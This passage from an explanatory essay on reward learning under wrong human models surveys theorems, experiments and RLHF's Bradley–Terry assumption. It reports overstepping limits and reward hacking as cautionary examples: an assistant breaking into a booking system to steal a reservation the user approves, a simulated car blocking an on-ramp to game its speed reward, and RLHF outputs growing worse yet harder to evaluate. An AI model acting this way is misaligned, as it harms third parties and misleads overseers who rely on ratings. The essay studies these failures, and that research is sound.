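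The loans are a more serious problem. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and they set non-identifiability aside as a separate question. Their condition on c also rules out loans, because changing the size of a loan does not change behaviour under the assumed model. The log-probabilities therefore have no curvature in that direction, and c would have to be zero. The theorem about discount factors depends on exactly such differences in reward. They are harmless when the human model is right, because they do not affect which policies are best, but they can be harmful when it is wrong.

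Hong and colleagues average over data sets, while Skalse and Abate deny a guarantee if even one possible reward function gives a bad result. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a probabilistic analysis may be more relevant when some reward functions are known to be likelier than others. They also say that restricting the candidate reward functions could remove the bad cases, as long as the true one stays among them. For instance, a method that preferred small rewards would be unlikely to wrongly infer a loan of a million, but it might also miss a real case of a large benefit followed by a large cost.

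I would expect the pessimistic results to matter more as reward functions become more flexible.

The Lunar Lander experiment had only one unknown number, which leaves little room for invisible differences. A system learning a person's values in general would have many unknowns. But the theorems do not show how often a real method would choose a bad reward function. Hong and colleagues do not bound how badly a robot would perform either, because someone could always design an environment that magnifies a small disagreement about rewards. This gap is large because people usually infer a reward function in order to use it somewhere new.

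### People who are still learning, and situations only partly seen

Some errors in a human model shrink on their own. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who knows only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero can do nearly as well as the viewer by treating the viewer's latest choice as the favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the viewer's.

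But the observer may learn nothing about the other genres. Someone who watches a thriller every night may dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function from such a person's choices.

Steinhardt and Evans get a better result for a viewer who makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimates of each genre, if those estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can count how often the viewer picks each genre and convert the frequencies into rewards. The average error then approaches zero, as long as no genre becomes vanishingly rare. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest choice, so it is multiplied by 100 if the rarest genre is watched 1% of the time. These guarantees apply only to people who correct their mistakes, so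 they don't cover a lifelong procrastinator.

A system can also be wrong about the situation in which a person acted. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study systems that learn from people's comparisons of recorded interactions but have data on only part of what happened. The system estimates the rest, which may include the person's goals, with a learned model of how situations develop. These estimates are called the system's beliefs.

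Each belief update adds a new error. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error is at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error from one step, where α describes how slowly old errors fade. If α is 0.9, the multiplier is 10. Part of their bound on the resulting reward error disappears as people supply more comparisons, but the rest remains however many they supply, because it comes from the faulty model of the situation.

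The proof requires α to be below 1, so the hidden part of the situation must change fairly quickly. A goal that never changed would violate this condition. Zolnouri and Cayci also assume people's comparisons follow the human model exactly, so their limit does not cover the kind of error Steinhardt and Evans described.

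## What has been done about it, and does it matter for language models?

Shah republished the two posts in November 2018 as steps in a longer argument about whether an AI system could learn people's values well enough to pursue them better than people do. Unless such a system knew where people go wrong, it could only copy them. Shah first reprinted an argument by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that no system can learn people's biases and values together without further assumptions. That left the option of writing a model of human bias by hand. In a note above Steinhardt's post, Shah accepted that such a model would be incomplete and inaccurate. He still expected it to do better than assuming perfect rationality, and thought researchers could improve it as they noticed failures. He used Steinhardt's post to explain why a wrong model is worse than it may seem.

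Shah and colleagues cited both posts for the same purpose a year later. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that allows for hyperbolic discounting but not for bad estimates might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) also cites the joint post.

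Joar Skalse, who proved the more pessimistic sensitivity theorems with Abate, made the problem part of a research programme. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse (2025) calls it "crucial" to know how learning methods behave when their assumptions about people are wrong, because nobody should expect to get those assumptions exactly right. He thinks that if a mostly accurate human model gives a mostly accurate reward function, IRL could use far more data than methods that need human labels. If it doesn't, he writes, "we should probably give up on IRL". The outside papers he recommends include one by Armstrong but neither of the 2017 posts.

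Steinhardt (2023) returned to the gap between what people want and what a system learns from them, but in different terms. *Aligning Massive Models*, a talk he gave at OpenAI, discussed people's ratings of language models' answers. A rater may be unable to tell advice that is good in the short term from advice that is good in the long term, or to see whether an answer adds to polarisation. He presented this alongside reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designer intended.

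One of his examples was a traffic simulator that rewarded a self-driving car for the average speed of all the cars on a highway. With a small neural network, the car learned to merge smoothly. With a larger one, it stopped on the on-ramp so that no other car could join and slow the traffic down. Engineers had written that reward themselves, so the error didn't come from a wrong human model. But the example supports the worry that an error in a reward function can do little harm until a more capable system optimises it.

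### Learning the biases as well

Letting the system learn the human model along with the reward function runs into the non-identifiability described earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far that problem goes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner is the human model, and it contains all the person's biases. If π is the person's policy, the system needs a pair for which

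p(R) = π

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and gives π whatever it is.

A preference for simple explanations would remove the absurd pairs if they were complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, Alice relaxed for eight days and worked on the ninth. She may care about nothing and follow a fixed timetable. She may be fully rational and want exactly what she did, or she may want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it.

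A program for any of these absurd explanations needs little more than a description of what Alice does. A sensible explanation must contain that description too, at least implicitly, because applying its planner to its reward function must reproduce her behaviour. So none of the absurd explanations can be much longer than the shortest possible one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the sensible explanation adds about two minus signs, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether Alice wants the paper finished or unfinished.

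Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a whole person is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the explanation first.

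Evidence about how the person reasons may help. In another of their examples, a poker player holds a hand that beats anything her opponent could have except four tens, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and be judging his hand by the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand by his confident manner. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but the call is consistent with both. Her reasoning would show which is right if an observer knew what each part of it referred to.

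Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose values remain ambiguous even when its complete program is known. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a third button, X, and then presses a second button until the next press of X. If the agent values pressing the first button, pressing X is like forcing brain surgery on it, but if it values pressing the second, X frees it from a tiresome obligation. X might also change which button it enjoys pressing.

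Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One reader thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. The reader's example was that someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, doesn't want the reverse of everything they do. Armstrong replied that each such example excludes very little, and that adding enough of them amounts to writing the reward function by hand. He also said he wanted to make IRL work. His theorem shows that IRL can't work without such assumptions, but it doesn't establish how many are enough.

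### Twelve kinds of simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions in experiments with simulated agents. Both sets assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations. The first adds that people are nearly rational, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate perfect planning before fitting it to observed behaviour. The second adds that the designer already knows what people want in some tasks, so the network first learns their biases from those tasks.

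The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, and others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how often their moves would succeed. Each kind had a version with random noise and one without. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner earned when using the inferred reward functions. Each of the first two columns averages the results for six kinds of people.

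| How the system modelled people | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-rational start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumed near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

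Learning the human model beat both fixed assumptions on average. The maze results described earlier showed that learning failed almost completely without either extra assumption, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the benefit of learning was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network that only approximates one. Their results support this for people who act without noise. For noisy people, the exact method did far worse than either way of learning, presumably because it treated random moves as deliberate.

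In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he had been surprised that knowing some of the rewards helped so little. Filan suggested obtaining such knowledge from real people by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. This relies on another assumption about people, that they maximise expected utility.

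Shah had started the work believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so researchers had to find the right one. By 2020 he no longer believed this, and was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He expected a helpful assistant to learn what people want mainly by reading, asking and checking its plans with them, and expected much less than a fifth of the work to resemble IRL. He also came to think the Boltzmann-rational model reasonable, because it makes better actions more likely and rules none out. Skalse and Abate's theorem partly supports him, but Shah acknowledged that an AI using the model would still treat a systematic mistake as something the person wanted.

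### What a comparison assumes

Wrong human models matter for language models trained on rewards inferred from people. Skalse considers the objection that reward functions are outdated because prompting and imitation can produce similar behaviour. He replies that those methods are limited to what people already know how to do, while a system that maximises a reward can invent new strategies, as in chess. Chess is not an ideal example, because its rules define winning and nobody has to infer it, whereas most requests to a chatbot come with no rule that defines success.

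Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with people's judgements. Raters compare two outputs, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r is the reward model's score. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model for a choice between two options, so an answer that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time, as lemonade did against tea. It is a human model because it assumes that raters know how good each answer is, share one scale of value, and make only random mistakes.

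Dragan led the Berkeley laboratory behind several of the studies above and now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), she describes what happens when raters see only part of what an assistant did. In her example, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves.

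Suppose a real booking is worth 3 points more to users than an honest "no tables", and a stolen one is worth 5 points less (these figures are invented). Users who can't tell a stolen booking from a real one will prefer the stolen one to the honest answer 95% of the time, and the reward model will score it 3 points above the honest answer. More ratings of the same kind will make that estimate more precise.

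Dragan also reports an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere on a task with a known reward function. After RLHF, human evaluators thought the system had improved, but it had become worse and its outputs had become harder to evaluate. The experiment does not show how much of the decline was due to the formula and how much would come from optimising hard against any imperfect score.

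Raters also differ. Suppose six in ten prefer brief answers by 2 points and four in ten prefer detailed ones by 4. Brief answers then win 54% of comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores them 0.14 points higher. But on average, raters prefer detailed answers by 0.4 points. The formula has let the majority's weaker preference narrowly outweigh the minority's stronger one, at least if a point means the same to everybody. Economists call the study of how to combine conflicting preferences social choice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes it in a chapter on RLHF.

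A third difficulty arises when raters judge the quality of decisions instead of adding up rewards. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a door. Two clips start from the same place, but the robot takes two steps towards the door in the first and two steps away in the second. The total is −2 in both, so the formula predicts an even split, even though the robot in the second clip ends up four steps further from the door. If raters respond to regret, meaning how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done, and regret replaces reward in the formula, they would prefer the first clip 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices may reward being near the door for its own sake, and a robot trained on it might wait there without going in.

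This problem shrinks when raters compare complete attempts. If the attempts start from the same point and the results of each action are predictable, regret is the best possible total reward minus the actual total, so regret and total reward rank the attempts identically. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes comparing whole attempts, partly to limit errors from wrong models of preference. Its simulated raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so its experiments don't measure those errors. The problem is probably smaller when raters compare two finished answers to one question than when they judge fragments of a long task.

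### Could the system notice?

Some researchers have robots look for signs that a person's input does not fit. Some of these methods flag input that none of the available reward functions explains well. Others look for aspects of a task that a person taught badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, take the second approach and add attention to the Bradley–Terry formula:

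P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)))

Each φₗ measures one feature of a movement, such as how close a mug of coffee comes to a person. The weight wₗ is how much the user cares about that feature, and βₗ is how much attention they paid to it. If the user's demonstrations kept the mug away from a laptop but were careless about its distance from the person, the robot discards what it inferred about that distance. It then asks the user to compare movements that differ in how close the mug comes to the person, and tells them to look at that feature.

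In simulations with a robot arm, discarding the unreliable inferences beat a standard method, which kept them, by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. This gives some idea of how much worse a robot learns when it assumes that its teacher attended to everything. The simulated users paid attention exactly as the formula assumed, so the figure may overstate the method's advantage. In a study with real users, though, the corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred rewards.

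Methods like these can catch an error only if it shows up in the data. They would probably detect a problem with Alice's behaviour, since the Optimal model could account for it only as nearly random, but they would miss the stolen reservation because the users' approval fits the formula.

The best objection to the 2017 argument relies on a more ambitious version of value learning. The commenter on Steinhardt's post who expected a capable system to abandon the straight line was talking about value learning, which he or she described as a whole research project in anthropology. A system that could carry out that project would drop a poor theory of people just as readily. Language models make this more plausible. When Dragan began working on alignment in 2015, she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone valued it. She says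 Google's Gemini now knows that the person probably cares about it.

Language models may also supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions. A model trained on what people write about one another could absorb many of these assumptions.

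Dragan answers that training does not optimise for what a language model has learned about people. The model may be able to predict that users would object to a stolen reservation, but RLHF rewards it according to a separate reward model, fitted to ratings from users who didn't know about the theft. Improving the language model's knowledge of people does not correct those ratings. Developers would have to extract that knowledge and make it the training target.

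One way to learn what people want is to ask a language model, which Dragan considers promising. But she gives an example in which a model was asked whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if improving their lives were very costly. It said no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked only for a yes or no. The example dates from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values also change with the order of the questions. Developers who used a model's answers as the target would still have to decide which wording of the question to trust.

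Another proposal is to keep the system uncertain about the reward function. Dragan thinks this would help with accidental patterns. If raters liked answers containing a few emojis, an uncertain system would not conclude that they wanted emojis everywhere. It would help less with systematically biased feedback, because she expects the system would still infer the wrong things. Her example is a user who wants to be rid of an addiction but gives better ratings to an assistant that indulges it, much as Bob's behaviour suggested that he valued smoking. The robot in the peanut example also started out uncertain, and this did not prevent its mistake.
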